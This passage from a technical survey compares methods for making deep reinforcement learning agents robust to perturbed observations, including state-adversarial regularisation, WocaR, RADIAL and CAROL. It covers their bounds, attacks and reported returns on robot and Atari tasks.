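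A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates a value for each of a few possible actions and picks the action with the highest value, so a disturbance either changes the choice or has no effect on it. Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on how far any other action's value can exceed the preferred action's, and the regulariser lowers this bound until the preferred action leads by a small margin throughout the box.

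### The maximal action difference attack

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack runs the same search on a finished policy. In each state, it uses SGLD to find the observation that maximises the squared change in the action, weighted by 1/σ² for PPO. It needs no critic, so a badly trained critic cannot weaken it, but it does not measure whether the new action does any harm.

State-adversarial training penalises the changes in action that the MAD attack maximises, so its agents should hold up well against that attack. On Hopper, the PPO agent trained with convex relaxation had a return of 3704 without an attack and 3443 under MAD. The robust Sarsa attack, which uses the specially trained critic that revealed the ordinary Walker2d agent's weakness, reduced the Hopper agent's return to 1236. A policy that loses little return to a search for large changes in its actions can therefore still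 lose two thirds of it to another attack.

### Nominal and attacked returns in 2020

The table gives the nominal return followed by the lowest average return under any of five attacks. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot, and Reacher is an arm that must touch a target.

| Algorithm and task (ε) | Ordinary training | Regulariser with SGLD | Regulariser with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper (0.075) | 3168 / 734 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
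| PPO, Walker2d (0.05) | 4620 / 914 | 4912 / 2468 | 4487 / 2076 |
| PPO, Humanoid (0.075) | 5271 / 884 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |
| DDPG, Ant (0.2) | 1487 / 142 | 2186 / 2007 | 2254 / 1820 |
| DDPG, Hopper (0.075) | 3302 / 606 | 3068 / 1609 | 3128 / 1202 |
| DDPG, Inverted pendulum (0.3) | 1000 / 92 | 1000 / 423 | 1000 / 1000 |
| DDPG, Reacher (1.5) | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 | −5.2 / −12.4 |
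| DDPG, Walker2d (0.05) | 1870 / 790 | 3318 / 1210 | 4540 / 1986 |

The regulariser raised the lowest attacked return on every task. It also clearly raised the nominal return on Humanoid, and on Ant and Walker2d with DDPG. The Humanoid result is the best supported, because Zhang and colleagues trained each version at least 15 times and the improvement was consistent. They had also retuned ordinary PPO there, raising its return from about 2000 to about 5000. They suggest that the regulariser helps where the state has many dimensions (376 for Humanoid) and ordinary training struggles. The Walker2d result fits this explanation, since ordinary DDPG's return there was less than half that of ordinary PPO, but it is less certain because the best agent's return varied by more than 1500 between episodes.

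Elsewhere, the penalty reduced nominal return by 5% to 7% on Hopper with DDPG. It also reduced return on Reacher. The largest loss came in later tests by Liang and colleagues, where the regulariser cut PPO's nominal return on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, from 7117 to 3632.

The results under these attacks do not show a general benefit from using bounds in training. With PPO, the agents trained with SGLD had higher returns under attack than those trained with convex relaxation on all three tasks, although SGLD uses only one observation per state. With DDPG, convex relaxation did better on the pendulum and Walker2d and worse on the other three tasks.

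Zhang and colleagues also trained agents directly on attacked observations. With PPO, this ruined the policies. On Hopper, the nominal return fell to 174 when they attacked half of the training steps. But PPO has no critic for individual actions, so they searched for observations that resembled a bad state instead of ones that would cause a bad action in the true state. The failure is therefore weak evidence about training on better attacks.

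### Certified actions, not certified returns

The second return in each cell of the table was measured under attack and is not a proven bound. The paper's certified results apply to single decisions. Zhang and colleagues trained DQN agents with convex relaxation on four Atari games and calculated the share of decisions for which they could prove that no disturbance within ε = 1/255 changes the action. This share was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. A Pong agent trained with PGD attacks instead had the same perfect score of 21 under attack, but they could certify none of its actions.

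If no action can change, the return cannot change either, so the Pong score is certified for the tested starting positions. This argument fails if some decisions remain uncertain. Ten uncertain steps with three possible actions each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different courses of the game.

For continuous actions, the certificates only limit how much the action can change. With DDPG, the regulariser made these limits a few times smaller on all five tasks. Without it, the proven range usually covered almost all possible actions. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most tasks, because it would require bounding the effect of each changed action on everything that follows.

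### Which changes lower the return

To illustrate the weakness of limiting action changes, Liang and colleagues compare two policies that take different routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both policies get home safely without disturbance, and both may react equally little to a false observation, but even a slight change of direction next to the bomb is fatal.

The regulariser can be larger where a disturbance does less harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a disturbance can change the action by 0.2 on open ground, where each unit of change reduces long-run reward by 1, and by only 0.05 next to the bomb, where each unit reduces it by 40. Because the regulariser squares the change, it is 16 times as large on open ground, even though the possible loss of reward is only 0.2 there, compared with 2 next to the bomb.

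Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), estimates this loss. For a next state s′, let A(s′) be the set of all actions that the policy could choose for some observation in the box around s′. The worst-attack Bellman operator T turns an estimate Q of long-run reward into a new one:

(TQ)(s, a) = E[r + γ · min Q(s′, a′)]

The minimum is over all a′ in A(s′), and E is the average over possible next states. This target uses the most harmful action an attacker could cause in s′, rather than the action the policy would take there, as an ordinary critic's target does. With γ = 0.9, the danger in the example lowers the target by 0.18 on open ground and by 1.8 next to the bomb.

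Each application of T shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least the factor γ, so repeated application converges to the same result from any starting point. Liang and colleagues prove that this result is the return after action a in state s if the strongest attacker disturbs every later observation. They cannot compute A(s′) exactly, so they enclose it between the bounds l and u on the policy's action. The enclosure may contain actions that no attacker can cause. Including them can only lower the minimum, so in theory the result is a lower bound on the worst-case return.

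### The worst-case critic

In practice, a second critic network learns these values alongside the ordinary one. It uses transitions the agent has collected anyway, so it needs no extra environment steps.

The learned values are not certified. For continuous actions, the program searches for the minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which can miss it and make the target too high. The network also fits its targets only approximately. The enclosure is in doubt too, because the pseudocode computes the policy's bounds with IBP, but the experiments are described as using PGD, which would not guarantee an enclosure. Liang and colleagues compared the critic's values with returns under a strong attack. The two followed the same trend during training but were on different scales, because training normalises the rewards.

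PPO makes actions with a high advantage more likely. The advantage estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. WocaR adds the worst-case critic's value to the advantage, with a weight that rises from 0 to 0.8 during training (0.5 on Ant). Raising this weight improves the return under attack and lowers the nominal return.

SA-SC, the set-based method that shrinks the set of values, also accounts for the effect on long-run reward, but it penalises upward as well as downward variation. In the earlier example, its penalty favoured an action with values between 8.4 and 8.5 over one with values between 9 and 11. WocaR would rank the second action higher, as both its average and its minimum are higher.

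WocaR also keeps the state-adversarial regulariser but multiplies it in each state by an importance weight, the difference between the highest and lowest value of any action there. For PPO, the program calculates the weight by subtracting the lowest worst-case value from the ordinary value of the state. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters. The weight is crude because it considers all actions, including ones that no allowed disturbance could cause. WocaR therefore still penalises some harmless changes, though less in states where the choice of action matters little.

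The weight improved robustness on all four robot tasks, including when Liang and colleagues added it to the original state-adversarial method. Without the regulariser, WocaR was less robust but still compared well with agents trained against learned attackers. The researchers conclude that most of the improvement comes from the worst-case critic.

### Stronger attacks and training time in 2022

By then, Zhang and colleagues had shown that finding the strongest adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's actions are false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang and Chen, 2021) used this result to train attackers much stronger than earlier ones. It also trained agents and attackers in alternation, a method called ATLA. According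 to *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), training the attacker's network roughly doubles the computation.

Liang and colleagues tested their agents with two kinds of learned attacker as well as MAD and robust Sarsa. The table again gives the nominal return and the lowest return under attack. PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA with a more efficient attacker.

| Task (ε) | PPO | State-adversarial PPO | PA-ATLA | WocaR |
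|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7117 / −660 | 3632 / 2512 | 6289 / 3840 | 6032 / 4269 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3167 / 160 | 3705 / 856 | 3449 / 1529 | 3616 / 2390 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4472 / 804 | 4487 / 1042 | 4178 / 2248 | 4156 / 2722 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5687 / −2580 | 4292 / −1296 | 5469 / 2986 | 5596 / 3164 |

WocaR had the highest attacked return on all four tasks, though its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant is small. Its nominal return was 15% lower than ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah, 7% lower on Walker2d and 2% lower on Ant, but 14% higher on Hopper. On Walker2d, the new attacks reduced state-adversarial PPO's return to 1042, about half its return of 2076 under the 2020 attacks. The nominal returns in the two papers match in both average and spread, so both results are probably for the same agent.

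None of the returns in this table are certified. Liang and colleagues use bounds on the policy to train it but do not report a proven limit on the return or even on the action.

WocaR trained faster than PA-ATLA. On Hopper, it took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps, compared with 5.2 hours and 5 million steps. State-adversarial PPO also used 2 million steps but took 3.0 hours. On Ant, the paper's table of training times lists 8.7 hours for WocaR and 12.3 for PA-ATLA, but the text gives 4 hours for WocaR. The gradient search for the worst action took 18% of WocaR's training time.

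The method also works with DQN, where there are few enough actions that it can find the minimum by checking each one. On BankHeist with ε = 3/255, its lowest return under attack was 754, compared with 489 for the state-adversarial regulariser. Its nominal return was slightly lower, at 1220 compared with 1245, and training took about 18 hours instead of 35.

### How the methods fare in 2025 and 2026

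Later tests found much lower attacked returns for WocaR, and at one radius a lower nominal return too. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports results for WocaR under six kinds of disturbance. At ε = 0.075, the radius Liang and colleagues used for Hopper, the nominal return was 3629, almost the same as theirs. The robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 1171, whereas Liang and colleagues had measured 3277 under that attack and at least 2390 under every attack they tried. At ε = 0.05, their radius for Walker2d, the nominal return was 4226 and the lowest attacked return was 1064, compared with their 2722. Both of the new minimums vary by about 1000 between episodes. At ε = 0.15, their radius for HalfCheetah and Ant, the nominal return was 4723 and the lowest attacked return was 2270, both below their figures for either task. Differences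 in training may explain part of the gap, but returns measured under one group's attacks are a weak basis for ranking methods.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise concludes that early robust methods were not robust enough against stronger attacks. It says WocaR performs well on tasks with high-dimensional observations and discrete actions.

Penalising changes in the action is still a standard approach, according to Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They derive new upper bounds on the return that a policy can lose to an attacker. Each bound is an existing regulariser plus the KL divergence between the nominal policy and the policy under the worst attack, which helps explain why a KL penalty works in practice.

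Andam and colleagues mainly criticise the fixed weight κ, which Zhang and colleagues had to choose from a list of candidates for each task. They instead treat robustness as a constraint on training and κ as its Lagrange multiplier, which determines how strongly the constraint counts against the return. Training then adjusts κ together with the policy. In a scheme of this kind, κ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy satisfies it with a margin. They evaluate the resulting agents with attacks, as the earlier papers did.

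## Bounding action values in Atari games: RADIAL

In a deep Q-network (DQN), the state-adversarial regulariser pushes the preferred action's value above all others by a fixed margin. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2020) objected that a fixed margin distorts the values of actions that are almost equally good. Their method, RADIAL, bounds the value of each action and penalises overlapping bounds more heavily where choosing the wrong action would do more harm.

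### A lower and an upper value for each action

In RADIAL's Atari experiments, each observation is a game screen reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. At ε = 1/255, a disturbance can change every pixel by up to one grey level. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the resulting range of brightness for each pixel through the network to compute lower and upper bounds on each action's value. If the lower bound of the preferred action exceeds the upper bound of every other action, no allowed disturbance can change the choice.

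If two intervals overlap, a disturbance might or might not change the choice. IBP usually makes the intervals wider than the real range of values. Even exact intervals can overlap without the choice changing, because each describes one action on its own. Suppose moving up is worth x + 1, moving down is worth x, and a disturbance can move x between −0.8 and 0.8. The two ranges overlap, but moving up is always better by 1.

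Oikarinen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using a network that splits each action's value into the value of the state, which all actions share, and the advantage of that action. They bound only the advantages, since a change in the shared part cannot affect which action is chosen.

### Using the bounds only to act

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) had already used value bounds without changing the training. Its method, CARRL, takes an ordinary DQN and chooses the action whose value has the highest lower bound. For example, suppose a car's network gives overtaking a value of 3, with bounds of 0.5 and 4, and braking a value of 2.5, with bounds of 2 and 2.8. An ordinary DQN would overtake because 3 is higher than 2.5, while CARRL would brake because 2 is higher than 0.5.

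In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same researchers bounded how much worse the cautious action can be than the best one. In the example, the best action for the true state is worth at most 4 and braking is worth at least 2, so braking is at most 2 worse. This guarantee covers one decision and relies on the network's own value estimates, which may be wrong.

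In a simulated task, the CARRL agent kept a greater distance from a moving obstacle as ε increased. Choosing among 11 actions took about 20 milliseconds. But nothing in ordinary training keeps the bounds tight. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, consider CARRL suitable only for observations with few dimensions.

### Penalising the overlap

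RADIAL changes the network instead. For a state in which the agent took action a, the overlap loss adds up one term for each other action y:

D(y) · max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + ½D(y)), with D(y) = max(0, Q(a) − Q(y))

D(y) is the gap between the two actions' values when the input is undisturbed. It weights the loss, so overlaps between equally good actions add nothing. It also sets the margin, since the term reaches zero only when the intervals are at least half this gap apart.

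In an example with two actions, the agent moves up, which the network values at 3, while it values moving down at 2. At first, both intervals extend 0.8 to either side:

| Case | Up | Down | Position of the intervals | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.2 to 3.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Overlap by 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Narrower intervals | 2.75 to 3.25 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 0.5 apart | 0 |
| Value gap of 2 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 0.4 apart | 1.2 |
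| Value gap of 3.2 | 4.4 to 6.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 1.6 apart | 0 |

Narrower intervals and a larger value gap both separate the actions, but only narrower intervals make the values less sensitive to the screen. With a value gap of 2, no disturbance can change the choice any more, but the loss is higher than at the start because the weight and the margin have both grown. Gradient descent does not take this growth into account, because the program treats D(y) as a constant. It raises the lower value of moving up and reduces the upper value of moving down, by either shrinking the intervals or shifting them.

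Shifting makes the value estimates wrong, and only the ordinary DQN loss counteracts the shift. With the published weights and fixed widths, if the correct value of moving up is 3, the estimate settles at about 3.14. Oikarinen and colleagues found a larger bias in the state-adversarial DQN, which consistently overestimated its values in the Freeway episode they plotted.

### Bounding the ordinary loss

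They also tried a second loss, an upper bound on the ordinary DQN loss under disturbance. It is the squared distance from the training target to the farther end of the interval for the action taken, plus, for every other action, the squared distance from the undisturbed value to the farther end of its interval. With a target of 3.2 for moving up, this bound is 1.0² + 0.8² = 1.64 for the starting intervals in the example, while the ordinary loss is 0.04.

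This loss penalises the width of every interval, even where the width could not affect the choice of action. If moving down were worth −10, its interval would still add 0.64 to the loss. The overlap loss did better on all four Atari games, by a large margin on some. On RoadRunner, the agent trained with the upper bound scored 40,815 without disturbance and 4,240 under attack at ε = 1/255, while the agent trained with the overlap loss scored 44,495 and 44,445.

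### Mixing the losses and raising ε

The total loss is κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the robust loss, with κ = 0.8 for DQN. RADIAL starts with an ordinary agent trained for 6 million steps and trains it for another 4.5 million, raising ε smoothly from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of those.

At ε = 0, each interval is a single point and the overlap loss is zero. In the example, if the widths grew in proportion to ε, the penalty would start at about 31% of the final radius. The agent can therefore adjust to small overlaps before the intervals become so wide that almost every pair overlaps.

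### Greedy worst-case reward

The bounds can also be used to test a trained agent. At each step, the program lists every action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound among all actions. It then takes the listed action to which the network assigns the lowest value. Oikarinen and colleagues call the total reward from playing this way the greedy worst-case reward (GWC).

The list contains every action that an allowed disturbance could cause, but GWC is not a certified return, because it can be higher than the true worst case. Suppose an attacker can make the agent go left or right. The network gives left a value of 5 and right a value of 4, but after going left the agent is easy to attack and can end up with 0, while going right is safe. The GWC calculation picks right because its value is lower, and the result is 4, although the true worst case is 0. GWC can also be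 too low, because loose bounds may put actions on the list that no disturbance can cause.

Following every sequence of listed actions would give a proven lower bound if the game and the policy are deterministic. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game, so Oikarinen and colleagues compared this bound with GWC only on the opening of Freeway, a game about crossing a road. The two measures agreed completely at three of the five radii tested. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC was too high in the other three.

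### Scores on four Atari games

All robust agents in this table were trained at ε = 1/255. The attack is ten-step PGD, which searches for any change of action, not specifically a harmful one. Each score is an average over 20 games.

| Game | DQN training | Nominal | Attack, 1/255 | Attack, 3/255 | Attack, 5/255 | GWC, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Ordinary | 1325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
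| | State-adversarial | 1237.6 | 1237.0 | 1213.0 | 1130.0 | 1196.5 |
| | RADIAL | 1349.5 | 1349.5 | 1348 | 1182.5 | 1344.5 |
| Freeway | Ordinary | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | State-adversarial | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 30.0 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 |
| Pong | Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 | −21.0 |
| | State-adversarial | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 |
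| | RADIAL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | Ordinary | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | State-adversarial | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3350 | 0 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

RADIAL's nominal scores are within 3% of the ordinary agent's on every game. Longer training may partly explain this, because RADIAL continued from the ordinary agent for another 4.5 million steps. The full training took 17 hours, compared with 35 for the state-adversarial method.

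On RoadRunner, the state-adversarial agent lost little under the weakest attack but had a GWC of 0. Its bounds certified only 60% of its decisions, compared with 99% for RADIAL. Its policy may be fragile in ways that PGD missed, or its bounds may be loose. On BankHeist, an agent trained with the actor-critic algorithm A3C and no robust training shows the same gap. It scored 1109 without disturbance and 1102.5 under attack at 1/255, but its GWC was 0.5. RADIAL raised the GWC to 851.5 and reduced the nominal score to 1036.5.

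Tighter bounds during training did not consistently help. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced IBP with the tighter combination of IBP and a backward pass, RADIAL's scores on RoadRunner fell to 35,240 nominally and 18,315 at 5/255. The state-adversarial method, by contrast, scored 0 on BankHeist when it used plain IBP.

### Robust policies that barely react

The margin in the overlap loss strongly affects what the agent learns. With a margin of three quarters of the value gap instead of half, the agent scored 896 on BankHeist and 4870 on RoadRunner, and these scores were the same without disturbance and at every attack radius. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this margin was too strict and the policy collapsed into a simple one. With a margin of a quarter, the nominal score on RoadRunner was 20,385, less than half the score with the default margin.

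The upper-bound loss probably caused a similar collapse on Freeway. The agent trained with this loss scored 21.75 at every radius, a third lower than the ordinary agent's nominal score, and the bounds certified all of its decisions. One would expect these scores from an agent that hardly reacts to the screen.

### Unseen levels and simulated robots

For PPO, which learns action probabilities, Oikarinen and colleagues used an upper bound on the ordinary loss. To compute it, they replaced the probability of an action that turned out well with its lower bound, and the probability of one that turned out badly with its upper bound. If a robot's mean action lies between 0.3 and 0.6, a good action of 0.5 gets the probability density it would have with a mean of 0.3, the end of the range farther from 0.5.

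They tested this version on ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels and then also played levels from the full range.

| Game | Training | Training levels, nominal | Training levels, attack at 5/255 | Full range, nominal | Full range, attack at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | PPO | 30.20 | 8.79 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| | RADIAL | 28.03 | 27.50 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
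| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 3.32 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| | RADIAL | 7.12 | 7.34 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| | RADIAL | 6.59 | 6.83 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

RADIAL lowered nominal scores on the training levels by 7% to 24%. On the full range of levels, the loss disappeared on two games, but only when the agents always took the most probable action. When they drew their actions at random from the learned probabilities, RADIAL's nominal scores on the full range were 5% to 11% lower than ordinary PPO's.

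On the simulated robots, RADIAL had higher nominal returns than ordinary PPO on Walker2d (5252 against 3635) and Hopper (3738 against 2741), but 15% lower returns on HalfCheetah. Under the MAD attack at ε = 0.15, returns on HalfCheetah were 1484 for ordinary PPO, 4009 for RADIAL and 4173 for the state-adversarial agent. Stronger attacks than MAD might lower these returns much further.

### Stronger attacks and a curriculum of larger radii

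Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the released RADIAL agents with 30 steps of PGD instead of 10. On Pong at ε = 5/255, the score fell to −17.7, compared with a perfect 21 in the original test. They also used single-step attacks, some with 1000 random starting points. On BankHeist at 5/255, their strongest attack reduced the score to 581.5, about half the published figure. Both tests used perturbations larger than the training radius of 1/255, so they do not contradict any certificate.

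Wu and Vorobeychik make agents robust at larger radii with a curriculum that raises ε in steps of 1/255. At each step they train several copies of the agent and continue from the best one. A faster variant skips radii that the agent can already withstand. They can train with either RADIAL's overlap loss or attacked screens, and on BankHeist they also used one after the other.

The table gives the median of three complete runs under their strongest attack. The three radii, in units of 1/255, are listed beside each game.

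| Game (radii) | Training | Nominal | First radius | Second radius | Third radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (10, 20, 25) | RADIAL | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| | Curriculum, overlap loss | 21.0 | 21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 |
| Freeway (10, 15, 20) | RADIAL | 33.2 | 17.1 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 34.0 | 31.1 | 25.9 | 20.8 |
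| | Curriculum, overlap loss | 33.1 | 33.4 | 25.9 | 21.2 |
| BankHeist (5, 10, 15) | RADIAL | 1349.5 | 581.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Curriculum, attacks | 1307.5 | 1095.5 | 664.0 | 586.5 |
| | Curriculum, overlap loss | 1225.5 | 1225.5 | 1223.5 | 228.5 |
| | Curriculum, both | 1215.0 | 1093.0 | 1010.5 | 961.5 |

The curriculum did not lower the nominal score on Pong and barely lowered it on Freeway. On BankHeist, the agent that did best at the largest radius had a nominal score 10% below RADIAL's. The gain on Freeway is also less impressive at the largest radius, where both curriculum agents scored slightly below the agent that hardly seemed to react, which scored 21.75.

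Some of the improvement comes from much more training. Without skipping, the Pong curriculum took 66 runs of 4.5 million frames each, and skipping reduced this to about 19. RADIAL's robust training was a single run of that length. But more training alone was not enough, since a curriculum that trained only one copy per radius lost almost every point on Pong at 20/255.

One Pong agent also shows that testing with a single attack can overstate robustness. After a curriculum with the overlap loss, the agent kept a perfect score of 21 at 20/255 under 30 steps of PGD, but single-step attacks from 1000 random starting points reduced its score to −20.9. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the gradients of such networks were close to zero almost everywhere, so they gave PGD no useful direction for its steps.

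On ProcGen, they found that training on attacked screens could improve both the nominal score and the score under attack. On FruitBot's training levels, this training without a curriculum raised the nominal score from 30.20 with ordinary PPO to 31.14, and the score at radius 10/255 from 2.40 to 28.69. RADIAL scored −0.90 at that radius. They left out CoinRun because always taking the same action scores about as well as RADIAL at any radius, so RADIAL's steady scores on that game are weak evidence that it can extract useful information from a disturbed screen.

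### Brightness, blur and other natural changes

A screen can differ from those seen in training in ways other than a small change to every pixel. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary, state-adversarial and RADIAL agents when the screen was brighter, blurred, rotated, shifted, seen at a slight angle or marked by image compression. She measured the impact as the lost score divided by the largest possible loss, so 0 means no harm and 1 means the worst possible score, and averaged the results over ten runs.

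| Change | Game | State-adversarial | RADIAL | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | BankHeist | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| | Pong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| Compression | BankHeist | 0.960 | 1.0 | 0.984 |
| | Pong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.962 |
| Blur | BankHeist | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| | Pong | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.0 |

Rotation, shifts and changes of angle had an impact of at least 0.989 on every agent. These results do not support Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary agents are more robust. Almost every change ruined all three agents, and the clearest difference favours the state-adversarial agent, which was hardly affected by blur on BankHeist. However, Korkmaz chose the strength of each change using earlier tests on ordinary agents, which puts those agents at a disadvantage.

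She bases her conclusion on a second test, which varied the strength of compression, brightness, rotation and contrast. The ordinary agents lost less performance across a wide range of settings. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent.

If these numbers are grey levels, even the smallest shift is about three times RADIAL's training radius, so the certificates do not cover it. The result then shows that robustness within that radius can come with greater fragility outside it. It is still surprising, because PGD's search at ε = 3/255 included a uniform shift of 3 levels, and RADIAL kept most of its score on all four games in that test. Either Korkmaz's agents were less robust than the released ones, or PGD failed to find a very simple attack.

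Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training protects mainly against fine-grained patterns, since attacks add detail to the image, while brightness changes affect large areas. This explanation fits training on attacked screens better than training on bounds. The box in RADIAL's loss contains every pattern of changes up to one grey level, including a uniform change in brightness, so the training leaves out only larger changes, whether smooth or fine-grained.

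## Bounding the return of a whole episode: CAROL

RADIAL and the state-adversarial methods bound the effect of a disturbance on one decision. Summing these bounds does not bound the loss over an episode, because a changed action also changes the state, and the agent may then have to act in states it would never have reached undisturbed. In the two-step example that introduced certified returns, an observation error of up to 0.5 reduces the immediate reward by at most 0.5 in each of the two states on the undisturbed path. These losses sum to 1, but the worst-case loss over the episode is 2.

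Yang and colleagues, who devised that example, bound the whole sequence instead. Their method, CAROL (certifiably robust reinforcement learning), trains a neural network on observed transitions to model the environment during policy training, and passes boxes through the policy and the model in turn. The reachability analysis that Wendl and colleagues used has the same structure, but it needs the system's differential equations instead of a learned model.

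### A rollout with boxes

The model predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. To bound the return over T steps, the program starts from a single state and repeats these operations:

1. It widens the box of possible states by ε in every coordinate, which gives the box of possible observations.
2. It propagates this box through the policy to get a box of actions.
3. It propagates the box of states and the box of actions through the model to get the next box of states and an interval of rewards.
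4. It widens both results by a limit m on the model's error.
5. It adds the reward interval to the running total.

The lower end of the total is the worst-case return for this rollout. The sequence of boxes serves as the certificate because anyone with the policy and the model can check each step.

Environments and policies can also be random. The program draws the random part of each transition in advance, adds it to the boxes, and averages the worst-case returns over N such rollouts. It computes the worst case separately for each draw, as if the adversary knew all the noise to come. A real adversary cannot do better than that, so the average is still a valid lower bound, though it may be too pessimistic. The distribution of the noise must not depend on the state, because otherwise the program would have to add a different amount of noise at each point of the box.

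### Why the two-step bound is exact

In the example, s starts at 1, the action equals the observed state, and s + a gives both the reward and, apart from noise that averages zero, the next state. If the adversary shifts the two observations by v₀ and v₁, the expected rewards are

2 + v₀ and 4 + 2v₀ + v₁

and the expected return is 6 + 3v₀ + v₁. The first shift counts three times because it changes the first reward, the next state, and the action that the agent takes there. With both shifts at −0.5, the return is 4.

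The boxes give the same number. The first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second observation and action lie between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The lower ends of the two rewards add up to 4. Interval arithmetic takes the worst value of each term separately, but the bound is exact here because the same shifts are worst for every term.

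This changes if the policy's action offsets the state, for example if the action is minus the observed state, so that the two cancel in s + a. The state box then more than doubles in width at each step, as the loose bounds did for the distance-reducing controller with k = 1. The certified return is −2 after two steps and −1018 after ten, while the true worst cases are −1 and −5.

A controller that keeps a robot upright has to oppose deviations in this way, so boxes tend to be loosest for policies that correct their own errors. Yang and colleagues chose boxes over tighter sets such as zonotopes because the tighter sets take more computation and may be hard to differentiate.

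### A limit on the lost return

CAROL's training loss compares two rollouts from the same state in the learned model. One is undisturbed and has the return R₀, and the other uses boxes and has the lower bound R_min. The difference R₀ − R_min is a proven limit, within the model, on how much return a disturbance can take away. Training tries to keep it below a threshold Δ by minimising

ordinary policy loss + λ · (R₀ − R_min − Δ)

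over the policy's weights. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, rises and falls like κ in the scheme of Andam and colleagues. In the two-step example the difference is 6 − 4 = 2. With Δ = 1.5 and a step size of 0.1 for λ, each update raises λ by 0.05 until the policy begins to change. With Δ = 3, λ falls to 0 and the policy trains as if there were no adversary.

A fixed penalty on the size of an action set has no such stopping point. Its weight determines how strongly training shrinks the set, but we can't tell from η_μ = 0.1 how much return an agent may lose, whereas Δ is in units of return. CAROL's constraint also does not penalise an action that can vary widely without affecting the reward, but SA-PC and the state-adversarial regulariser do.

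However, the constraint limits the loss relative to the policy's own nominal return. Yang and colleagues describe it as keeping the worst-case reward above a threshold, but that threshold moves with the policy. If the action in the two-step example is k times the observed state, the best policies that satisfy different limits are:

| Δ | Largest allowed k | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
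| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A stricter limit lowers both the nominal and the worst-case return. The policy with k = 0 does not use its observations, so the adversary cannot reduce its return, but it still has the lowest worst-case return in the table. The constraint raises the worst-case return only where it reduces the loss to the adversary by more than it reduces the nominal return. Maximising R_min directly would avoid this problem but would no longer set a limit on how much a disturbance may reduce the return.

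### Training looks one step ahead

The rollout can have any length, but Yang and colleagues trained with one-step rollouts in all their experiments, so the constraint covers only the immediate reward. In the two-step example with k = 1, it would include the loss of 0.5 from the first shift but not the further loss of 1 that the same shift causes in the next step.

The method is closer to its predecessors than the term "episode-level" robustness suggests. Like the state-adversarial regulariser, its training loss covers one disturbed decision at a time, although it measures the effect in reward instead of by how much the decision changes. The loss reflects effects on later states only indirectly. A running robot, for example, earns most of its reward from forward speed, so an action that would slow it down also lowers the immediate reward, but an action that starts a fall without changing the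 speed may leave the immediate reward unchanged.

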